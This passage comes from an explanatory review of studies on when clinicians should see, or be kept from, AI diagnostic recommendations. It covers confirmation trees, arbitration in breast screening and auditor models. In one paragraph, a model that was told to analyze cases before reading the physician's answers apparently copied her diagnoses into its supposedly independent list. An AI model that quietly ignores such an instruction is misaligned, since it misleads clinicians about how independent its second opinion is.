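The low starting accuracy also casts doubt on the finding that physicians resisted wrong advice. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, but it could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. The lay people, whose task was much easier, started at 69.7% and lost between 14.6 and 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, depending on the kind of explanation. The hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, whose accuracy also had further to fall, did worse with a biased model. Xu and colleagues' physicians may well have been better than lay people at spotting errors, but this experiment could hardly have detected it.

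Finally, physicians in the experiment's AI-first order had to give their final answer from memory of the AI's recommendation, whereas a clinic would normally leave it on the screen. Hiding it may have helped them reconsider, or made them lose track of a useful suggestion. The comparison of final answers therefore mixes the effect of order with the effect of having the AI's output in view.

### What a first answer costs

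None of these experiments measured token first answers directly, and volunteers who know researchers will score their answers probably give fewer token ones than busy clinicians would. There are hints of the problem, though. The veterinary form started with every finding marked absent, so a radiologist could record a provisional judgment without doing anything. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 clinician-first physicians didn't follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in the case without their answers. A hospital could watch for token answers by checking how long clinicians spend on their first judgments and whether those judgments get worse once clinicians know an AI will follow. It would need these checks anyway if it used first judgments to audit the AI.

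The eight veterinary radiologists in the clinician-first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, many of the answers they kept must have been wrong. They often spent little time looking at its output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that returning to a finished task is tiring, and the radiologists had already worked through 33 findings on each X-ray.

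Physicians with a single difficult diagnosis to make changed their answers more readily. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses after reading PULSE's answer. In Everett and colleagues' clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Recording an answer doesn't always make clinicians stick to it. How unsure they are and how much work it takes to look again may matter more.

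The veterinary radiologists in the clinician-first group were also less likely to ask for help. When they saw a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the AI-first group. These figures are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for second opinions. Still, a disagreement with the AI is a natural reason to consult someone, and clinicians who have already made up their minds may not treat it as one.

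The extra time was modest. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per X-ray in both orders, possibly because the clinician-first group skimmed the AI's output. Everett and colleagues' clinician-first physicians took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, which would add half an hour to a day with 20 such patients. Clinicians may object to the delay more than its length suggests. When the AI came first, the veterinary radiologists rated its contribution to their speed at 4.2 on a seven-point scale and found it useful for 36% of the images. When it came second, the figures were 2.5 and 17%.

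If the clinician answers first, that answer can also bias the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's "independent" list 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

How much this matters depends on the model and on whether the clinician is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 model configurations on published case records. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning turned on. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure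 recovered the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on. A simpler solution is to run the AI on the case alone and save its answer before the clinician enters hers.

Everett and colleagues' trial is therefore not a fair test of the clinician-first order. Physicians in that group often received a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which may be why they did slightly worse than the AI-first group.

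### Making clinicians compare the two answers

The order determines whether a clinician has formed her own opinion before she sees the AI's, but it doesn't make her compare the two. Everett and colleagues added a joint summary to prompt that comparison. After the physician and the model had each analyzed the case, the model listed every diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave the main evidence for and against it. The physician could then question the model before submitting a final answer.

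Such a summary could help with both stubbornness and deference. A physician who would have skimmed the AI's list sees which of its diagnoses she left out and why they might fit. One who tends to accept the AI's proposals sees the evidence against them, and her own rejected idea stays on the screen beside them. The veterinary radiologists saw flags showing what the AI had found, but no arguments against their own answers.

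The trial can't show how much the summary contributed, because both groups had access to it. The clinician-first group saw it automatically, except in the 10% of their cases where the model failed to produce it, and the AI-first group could choose to see it. In the earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' scores, and Everett and colleagues credit the larger gains in their own trial to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. Only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Their procedure also had everyone paste the whole case into the model, and giving it all the information may explain some of the gain.

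The summary also depends on the two opinions being independent. If the model has copied the physician's diagnoses, the summary will attribute them to both, and she will take the apparent agreement as confirmation.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest other ways to encourage scrutiny while showing the AI's output from the start. Radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI about a critical finding, or a second radiologist could review the case. Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it could increase deference to the AI. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would avoid that but take more time.

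Researchers have also tried changing the form of the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 247 physicians on complex cases for which the AI's treatment recommendations were known to be weaker than usual. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, all meant to leave room for the physician's own reasoning, and hid the advice in one randomly chosen case per physician. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. When unaided decisions are this poor, even a mediocre AI might improve them, so a hospital would have to test whether hiding the AI's advice helps.

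## Keeping the two judgments separate and combining them

In the clinician-first order, the clinician decides what to do when the AI disagrees with her, and she may keep her own answer, as the veterinary radiologists almost always did. A hospital could take that decision away from her by never showing her the AI's answer and settling disagreements some other way.

The simplest way to combine the two judgments is with a fixed rule. A breast-screening program could recall a woman if either the radiologist or the AI flags her mammogram, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. It could instead recall her only if both do, which raises fewer false alarms but catches fewer cancers. A rule that always follows the same one when they disagree is exactly as accurate as that one alone. To do better, a rule usually needs more information, such as how confident each of them is. The alternative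 to a fixed rule is to ask another person to decide.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure of this kind, the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it without hers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician decides.

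At least one person therefore approves every decision. The process is the same as the clinician-first order through step 1, but a colleague with no answer to defend then settles any disagreement.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with showing people the AI's advice, using 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In the four medical datasets, dermatologists judged skin lesions and endoscopists judged growths in the colon. In the other six, mostly lay people made judgments such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether an offender would be rearrested.

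The researchers in these studies simulated the tree using old data rather than testing it in a clinical trial. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the judgments of every possible pair of people who had assessed the case without advice, and calculated what the tree would have decided. The people counted as tiebreakers didn't know that anyone had disagreed, and no patient's care depended on their judgments.

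The tree was more accurate than shown advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Most of the gains in the four medical datasets were smaller than that, and two could be due to chance.

| Medical dataset | Tree's advantage over shown advice (points) | Cases that needed a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
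| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colon growths, expert endoscopists | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colon growths, less experienced endoscopists | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

Across all the datasets, the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (The article's main results put the lower figure at 22%, but its own table gives 20% for the expert endoscopists.)

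The tree did 10.4 points better than shown advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that hid recommendations mainly to guard against the AI's errors would therefore get less protection from this design than from showing the advice.

### Hits and false alarms

Berger and colleagues explain these results using signal detection theory, which describes how well people can tell a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is that the AI is right. In cases where the AI disagrees with a person's first answer, the hit rate (HR) is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is right, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often the person switches when it is wrong.

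Let $h$ be the accuracy of a person working alone and $a$ the accuracy of the AI. If people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, then

$$\text{accuracy with advice} = ha + h(1-a)(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-h)\,a\,\text{HR}$$

The first term covers cases that both get right. The second covers cases in which she is right, the AI is wrong and she stands firm, and the third covers cases in which she is wrong, the AI is right and she switches. In the tree, the tiebreaker has to be right instead. If everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, then

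$$\text{accuracy of the tree} = ha + h(1-a)\,h + (1-h)\,a\,h$$

Across the 10 datasets, the average hit rate was 0.34 and the average false-alarm rate 0.20. Take a clinician who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time. Both are right in 63.75% of cases. With advice, her accuracy is

$$0.6375 + 0.1125 \times 0.80 + 0.2125 \times 0.34 = 0.800$$

and the tree's is

$$0.6375 + 0.1125 \times 0.75 + 0.2125 \times 0.75 = 0.881$$

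An advantage of 8 points is almost twice what Berger and colleagues found, because real errors aren't independent. A case that fools the AI often fools people too. In their data, the tiebreaker was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. With those rates, the tree's accuracy falls to

$$0.6375 + 0.1125 \times 0.47 + 0.2125 \times 0.71 = 0.841$$

which is still better than showing advice but slightly worse than the AI's own 85%.

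The clinician in this example is right 80.0% of the time, the same as if she had tossed a coin in every disagreement. She has some discrimination, since she follows right advice more often than wrong advice, but she keeps her own answer so often that she loses the benefit. If she became more willing to switch but discriminated no better, her accuracy could rise to at most 85.2%, barely above the AI's. She would then be following the AI in about 96% of the disagreements in which it is right and 90% of those in which it is wrong. With perfect discrimination, her accuracy would be 96.3%.

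Explanations didn't reliably solve this problem. In 16 further comparisons, people saw the AI's advice with an explanation, or in a few cases only an explanation. The tree was clearly better in 11 of these and worse in three. All three came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. A tiebreaker with accuracy that close to chance adds nothing, while people who saw the AI's answer could follow something better than their own judgment.

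### When two people should overrule the AI

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other against the AI are right more often than not. With independent errors, this is true as long as

$$a < \frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

If each person is right 75% of the time, the tree improves on an AI that is right less than 90% of the time, such as one that is right 85% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the tree helps only if each person is right more than 87.5% of the time.

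Shared errors lower the limit. At the observed tiebreaker rates, the two clinicians in the example overrule the AI in about 11.4 of every 100 cases and are wrong in 6.2 of those.

An earlier analysis, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, political forecasts and rearrests. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than people. The case for using the tree instead of the AI alone therefore depends on wanting a person to approve every decision.

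In the same analysis, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Part of its advantage arises because people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to each other's than to the AI's, so the AI gave a more independent opinion than a second person would have.

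A hospital can also adjust the tree by changing the AI's threshold for flagging a case. A positive result requires a "yes" from only one clinician if the AI flags every case, and from both if it flags none. A cancer screening program would want a low threshold, because a missed tumor usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

### Hiding the answer or adding a person

Unlike showing people the AI's advice, the tree hides the AI's answer and brings in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI. The comparison on 10 datasets can't show how much each difference contributes, because the people who saw advice never had a colleague to consult.

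The accuracy of the second person, who acts as tiebreaker, seems to matter a great deal. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could rank people by their accuracy without AI. When the tiebreaker came from the top third, the tree beat showing people the AI's advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's accuracy. When the tiebreaker came from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse. The AI's answer was hidden in both cases, so hiding it can't explain the difference. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior clinicians as tiebreakers. That sounds sensible, but senior clinicians could also help colleagues who have seen the AI's advice.

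A fair comparison would let both designs use a second person. Suppose the clinician records her answer, then sees the AI's and may switch to it. If she still disagrees with the AI, a colleague who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues didn't test this design, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

The clinician initially disagrees with the AI in 32.5 of every 100 cases. She switches to the AI's answer in about 9.5 of them and is right to do so in 7.2. The colleague handles the remaining 23. The table assumes that the colleague is right as often in these cases as in the full set of disagreements.

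| Design | People per case | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy with observed tiebreaker rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 1.00 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer | 1.00 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1.33 | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer, colleague settles what is left | 1.23 | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| AI alone | 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

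In this example, the whole gain over showing the clinician the AI's advice comes from adding a colleague. Hiding the AI's answer from the clinician makes the result slightly worse and takes more of the colleague's time. When the clinician changes her answer after seeing the AI's, she is right about three times in four, more often than the colleague would have been in the same cases.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The disagreements in which a clinician stands firm aren't a random sample, so her colleague may be better or worse at judging them than the rest. Also, if standing firm meant sending work to a colleague, some clinicians might give in to save time, and others might stop thinking hard about a disagreement that someone else will settle. Only an experiment that gave both designs the same staff could show which effect is larger. But it would be a mistake to credit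 the 4.45 points to hiding the AI's answer.

### Tiebreakers who know what the AI said

Breast screening already has much of what a tree needs. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, and an arbiter or a panel settles disagreements. A hospital can replace one of the readers with an AI. But the arbiters usually know whose opinion they are reviewing, while Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers had not seen anyone else's answer.

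*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports the main result of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women: one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. This was enough to show that the AI could replace one of the two radiologists.

The consensus panels, though, seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI than on one from a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a radiologist and only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Yet the positive predictive value, the share of positive exams that turned out to be cancer, was 22% for the AI and 3.4% for the radiologists. The 22% must refer to recalled women, since the panels recalled so few of those the AI flagged.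 Multiplying the figures suggests that about 1% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 0.5% of the radiologists'.

British arbiters also overruled some of the AI's correct warnings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) covers mammograms from 50,000 women at two National Health Service centers. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that required arbitration. One human reader plus the AI did no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and took less work. The arbiters corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some of its flags on women whose cancers appeared later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

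Both designs used a human reader, an AI and arbitration, so they are closer to a real tree than the recombined data are. But they compared an AI reader with a human reader and didn't test hidden advice against shown advice. They suggest that hiding the AI's answer from the tiebreaker may matter more than hiding it from the first reader, because a panel that discounts the AI brings back the problem the tree is meant to avoid.

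An arbiter who can't see the AI's answer doesn't know which spot on the mammogram the AI marked as suspicious, so she may miss it too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a compromise in which two readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious regions marked. If this process finds more cancers, that is partly due to the senior readers' review, which might have found some of them without the AI.

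Arbitration also can't make up for a poor AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI was right 74.0% of the time as a first reader, compared with 84.5% for radiologists. It found cancers about as well as they did but raised many more false alarms. At the rate of cancer in ordinary screening, the researchers estimate that 208 women in every 1,000 would be recalled if the AI read first, compared with 168 if a radiologist did.

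### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

People wouldn't need a decision tree if they correctly combined the AI's answer with their own knowledge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) investigated what goes wrong, using the experiment in which 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that outperformed 78% of them.

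The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients in four settings: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This two-by-two design measures separately what the AI and the history add. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the history. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated its probability and recommended whether to follow it up. The researchers compared these answers with the consensus of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

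Some radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Others read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. This let the researchers see how the same radiologist changed her estimate for the same patient.

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates toward those predictions but didn't make the estimates more accurate. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided estimate would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so the prediction and the estimate contained different information.

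Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, only about a quarter of the correct amount in the model that fits the data best (0.26, where 1 is correct). Evidence that should have raised the odds of a finding tenfold raised them only about 1.8 times. The radiologists gave their own information nearly its full weight (0.87).

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, though both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, its lower figure is a reason for her to reduce her estimate. But 30% is also well above the usual 10%, so if she counts it as fresh evidence, she will wrongly raise her estimate.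 Fully independent evidence of that strength would raise it to 79%, and evidence a quarter as strong would still raise it to 59%.

The radiologists did something like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them.

These mistakes have different implications for hiding the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if someone's only mistake is giving the AI's evidence too little weight, seeing it won't make her do worse on average. She moves in the right direction but not far enough, as does a judge whose weight on advice is positive but too low. Egocentric discounting is therefore no reason to hide a recommendation, but ignoring the overlap can be, because it can move her in the wrong direction.

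Averaged over all the readings, the harm almost exactly cancelled the benefit. In about a quarter of the readings, the model implies that ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and seeing the AI's output cut her error by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale. In about a fifth, the model implies a move in the wrong direction, and her error rose by 4.3 points. In the rest, where she risked going too far, her error rose by 3.3 points.

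Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake justifies withholding the AI's answer. In their mathematical model, people always ignore the overlap, and the best design depends on how much of the AI's information they already have:

- With little overlap, showing the AI's answer helps even if the AI is weak.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so it is best to withhold its answer until the AI is good enough.
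- With heavy overlap, showing the answer is never the best choice. People should decide alone until the AI becomes better than they are, and the AI should decide alone after that.

If people never learn to use the AI better, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best choice in all three situations. The model also implies that an AI that reads only the scan, as the radiologist does, is a worse adviser than an equally accurate one with access to other information, such as old records. Hospitals that compare AIs only by accuracy would miss this difference.

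### Giving each case to a human or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide work between the AI and radiologists when diagnosing airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. The AI makes its prediction before anyone reads the X-ray, so a hospital can use it to choose whether to let the AI decide, give the case to a radiologist without the prediction, or give her both. The best choice minimizes the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 per patient.

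If missing the finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about half. Most of those should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Only a small share should go to one who does, because the predictions that helped radiologists were mostly confident ones, and in those cases the AI did better alone. Compared with having radiologists read every case without AI, the most accurate division of cases reduced errors and saved about $5 of radiologists' time per patient.

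If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, especially when errors were serious. Better training might be an alternative to hiding the AI's answer, though the experiment didn't test any training.

The calculation treats one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist has to look for everything on the X-ray. It also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, even if they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases and sent them the uncertain ones. Finally, the AI was an academic model from 2019, and a better model would leave fewer cases for which a radiologist is the better choice.

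AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a similar division, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms. Researchers applied the system to 41,469 past mammograms, which included 366 cancers. Like the tree, it keeps the human and AI judgments separate, but it saves labor because either the AI or the radiologists judge each case, not both.

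In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) predicted how well such divisions would work and then tested them. Lay participants checked whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested all five on new participants. Each prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The table gives the predictions and the accuracy of the AI alone.

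| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

(The fifth design, which showed people only a rough version of the estimate, had a predicted accuracy of 73.2%.)

Hiding the AI's estimate lowers performance by 6.2 points if people decide every case. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, hiding its estimate in the others lowers performance by only 0.3 points, because an uncertain estimate adds little information. A hospital that hides every recommendation and leaves every decision to clinicians would be using the worst design in the table.

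Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers often kept their own view when following the AI would have been better, but apparently for a different reason. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but were overconfident in their own information. If clinicians are like the fact-checkers, describing the AI's track record may help less than showing clinicians how often their own readings are wrong.

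The researchers then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

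## Showing some recommendations and withholding others

A hospital can leave every decision to clinicians and still hide some of the AI's recommendations from them. Ideally, it would hide only the recommendations that would mislead them. Software has to identify these before anyone knows the right answer, and it can do this in several ways.

| What decides | When the clinician sees the recommendation | What the hospital needs |
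|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | When the model's score is far enough from the uncertain middle | Thresholds set on past cases |
| An auditor (a second model that predicts the first one's errors) | When the auditor expects the recommendation to be right | Past predictions with known outcomes |
| Predicted benefit to the user | When seeing it should make her more accurate | Records of how people decide, preferably with and without the AI |
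| Disagreement | When it contradicts the answer she has already recorded | A first answer for every case |

A hospital can combine these rules, for example by showing only confident recommendations that contradict the clinician. Confidence is the easiest to use because most models already produce a score, but a threshold that works on old data may not work in the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where the data had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

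### A thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong. An auditor hides 200 recommendations, including 90 of the wrong ones. Clinicians see the other 800, of which 60 are wrong, so the accuracy of what they see rises from 85% to 92.5%. But the auditor has hidden more correct recommendations (110) than wrong ones (90).

Whether this helps patients depends on how clinicians would have used the hidden recommendations. Let $G$ be the amount by which a correct recommendation raises a clinician's chance of being right, and $L$ the amount by which a wrong one lowers it. As with the biased models earlier, hiding a recommendation helps once its probability $p$ of being wrong passes a break-even point:

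$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If $G$ is about 16 points and $L$ about 13, as in the earlier colonoscopy calculation, hiding a recommendation helps only when $p$ is above 0.55. In the example, $p$ averages 0.45 for the 200 hidden recommendations, so hiding them would result in about six fewer correct diagnoses.

The answer changes with the figures from *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), in which volunteers looked for animals in wildlife photographs. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. With these figures, the threshold is 0.37, and hiding the 200 recommendations would gain about two correct answers. The same auditor could therefore help people who are easily misled and harm those who use advice well.

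### Auditors in the emergency department

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated suppression using records of emergency patients from two American hospitals, about 60,000 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and up to 394,000 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die during the visit or go to intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days.

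The researchers trained three kinds of auditor. Two predicted whether the model was wrong, and the third predicted whether it was uncertain.

No clinicians took part. Brown and colleagues took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and altered them according to two rules:

1. The simulated clinician always accepted the AI's prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint. For everyone else, she accepted it 20% of the time.
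2. She accepted a prediction only if it was worse than her own assessment, because earlier studies suggest that clinicians are reluctant to dismiss a warning.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the range across the three auditors.

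| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with every prediction | Clinicians with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, even the best auditor lost at least half the benefit of showing every prediction. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, showing every prediction did a lot of harm, and withholding some prevented most of it. But at Beth Israel, clinicians would have done better still without the AI.

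Brown and colleagues also tested a simulated AI that gave the right answer 95% of the time. With this AI, showing every recommendation beat withholding some on all four tasks. On the triage task, one of the auditors left clinicians exactly as accurate as they were without the AI, so it must have hidden nearly every useful warning.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), Vanderbilt University's summary of the study, reports that suppression "improved overall performance" when the AI was better than clinicians. Performance did improve compared with clinicians working alone, but it improved more when they were shown every prediction. Suppression was best in only one of the eight combinations of task, hospital and AI, which was discharge at Vanderbilt with the realistic model.

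An auditor could also be unfair by hiding more predictions for groups of patients on whom the model does badly, leaving them with less help. But in the simulation, when the AI performed better than the clinicians, suppression was at least as fair as clinicians alone, measured by how much error rates differed by race, age and sex.

Under the second rule, the simulated clinicians never lowered their assessment of a patient's risk, so a wrong prediction of "low risk" could do no harm, and the simulation could not show any benefit from hiding it. In a real emergency department, preventing false reassurance might be one of the main reasons to want an auditor.

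### Learning when to advise

A correct recommendation is useless to a clinician who already has the right answer. Noti and Chen therefore trained their software to predict whether the AI would be more accurate than the person it was advising. They used pretrial release decisions, in which a judge estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court.

The training data were 6,250 risk estimates that 250 lay people had made for past defendants. The researchers labeled each estimate "advise" if an algorithm's estimate was closer to what happened, which was true a third of the time, and "do not advise" otherwise. They then trained a model to predict the label from the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate. Someone using the system makes an estimate first, and sees the algorithm's estimate only if the model predicts that it is better. Otherwise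 the person's first estimate stands.

The label works well here because a defendant either breaks the release terms or doesn't. The true answer is 0% or 100%, so moving towards the more accurate estimate always helps. The label would work less well for a quantity such as the percentage of tumor cells in an image. If the true value is 30%, and the pathologist estimates 25% and the AI estimates 38%, then the AI is further off, but the average of the two, 31.5%, is closer than either.

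Noti and Chen tested the method on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Violators rated low risk | Non-violators rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
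| At random | 0.755 | 44% | 39% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
| When the learned rule chose to show it | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it really was better than theirs | 0.825 | 38% | 20% |

The learned rule showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases and did slightly better than always showing it (the last row shows how much better a perfect rule would do). But people working with the learned rule missed about half of the defendants who went on to break their terms, more than any other group did. A screening program that adopted such a rule for its better average score could miss more cancers.

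People also followed the advice more closely when they saw it less often. They moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when the learned rule chose when to show it, compared with 32% when they always saw it. The rule may have caused part of this difference by picking better moments. But when advice was shown at random, people who happened to see less of it also followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". If the same happened in the example of 1,000 recommendations, each of the 60 remaining errors might do more harm than before.

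People who always saw the algorithm's estimates also started to imitate them. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and these people almost stopped predicting zero, even though people's zeros were more accurate than their average estimate. People with the learned rule kept predicting zero about as often as people who had no advice. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a related policy that withholds advice on familiar cases to keep the user engaged. Decisions under this policy were right 91% of the time, compared with 85% when advice was always shown and 77% when it was never shown, though this result depends on the assumption that frequent advice makes people less engaged.

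Later work tries to predict the benefit more directly. *The Value of AI Advice* also accounts for the time an expert spends resolving a disagreement with the AI, so its system withholds advice that the expert would probably reject. Its evidence so far comes from simulated experts.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the benefit for a case $x$ as

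$$\text{benefit}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

where $r_0$ is the expected error of a typical person who doesn't see the information and $r_1$ is the expected error of one who does. They prove that the best rule shows the information in the cases with the largest positive benefit, up to whatever limit the budget sets. Since nobody can decide the same case for the first time twice, estimating the two errors takes different people, some with the information and some without it. A hospital could collect such data by showing recommendations at random for a while, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) works out how to learn a rule from a trial of that kind.

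Giacchetta and colleagues also prove that a badly estimated rule can be worse than never showing anything, because it may show information in cases where the information does harm. In their two user studies, the learned rule did better than or about as well as letting people choose when to see the AI's prediction. They suspect that people are less likely to follow a prediction that simply appears than one they have asked for.

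### An alert after a normal reading

The largest real-world test of a disagreement rule comes from German breast screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German program, a consensus conference discusses any mammogram that either of its two readers finds suspicious. In the study, called PRAIM, radiologists could use software that handled mammograms in three ways:

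- It tagged 57% of them "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan.
- It rated about 1.5% highly suspicious but at first kept this hidden. If the radiologist read the scan as normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject it.
- It gave no opinion on the rest.

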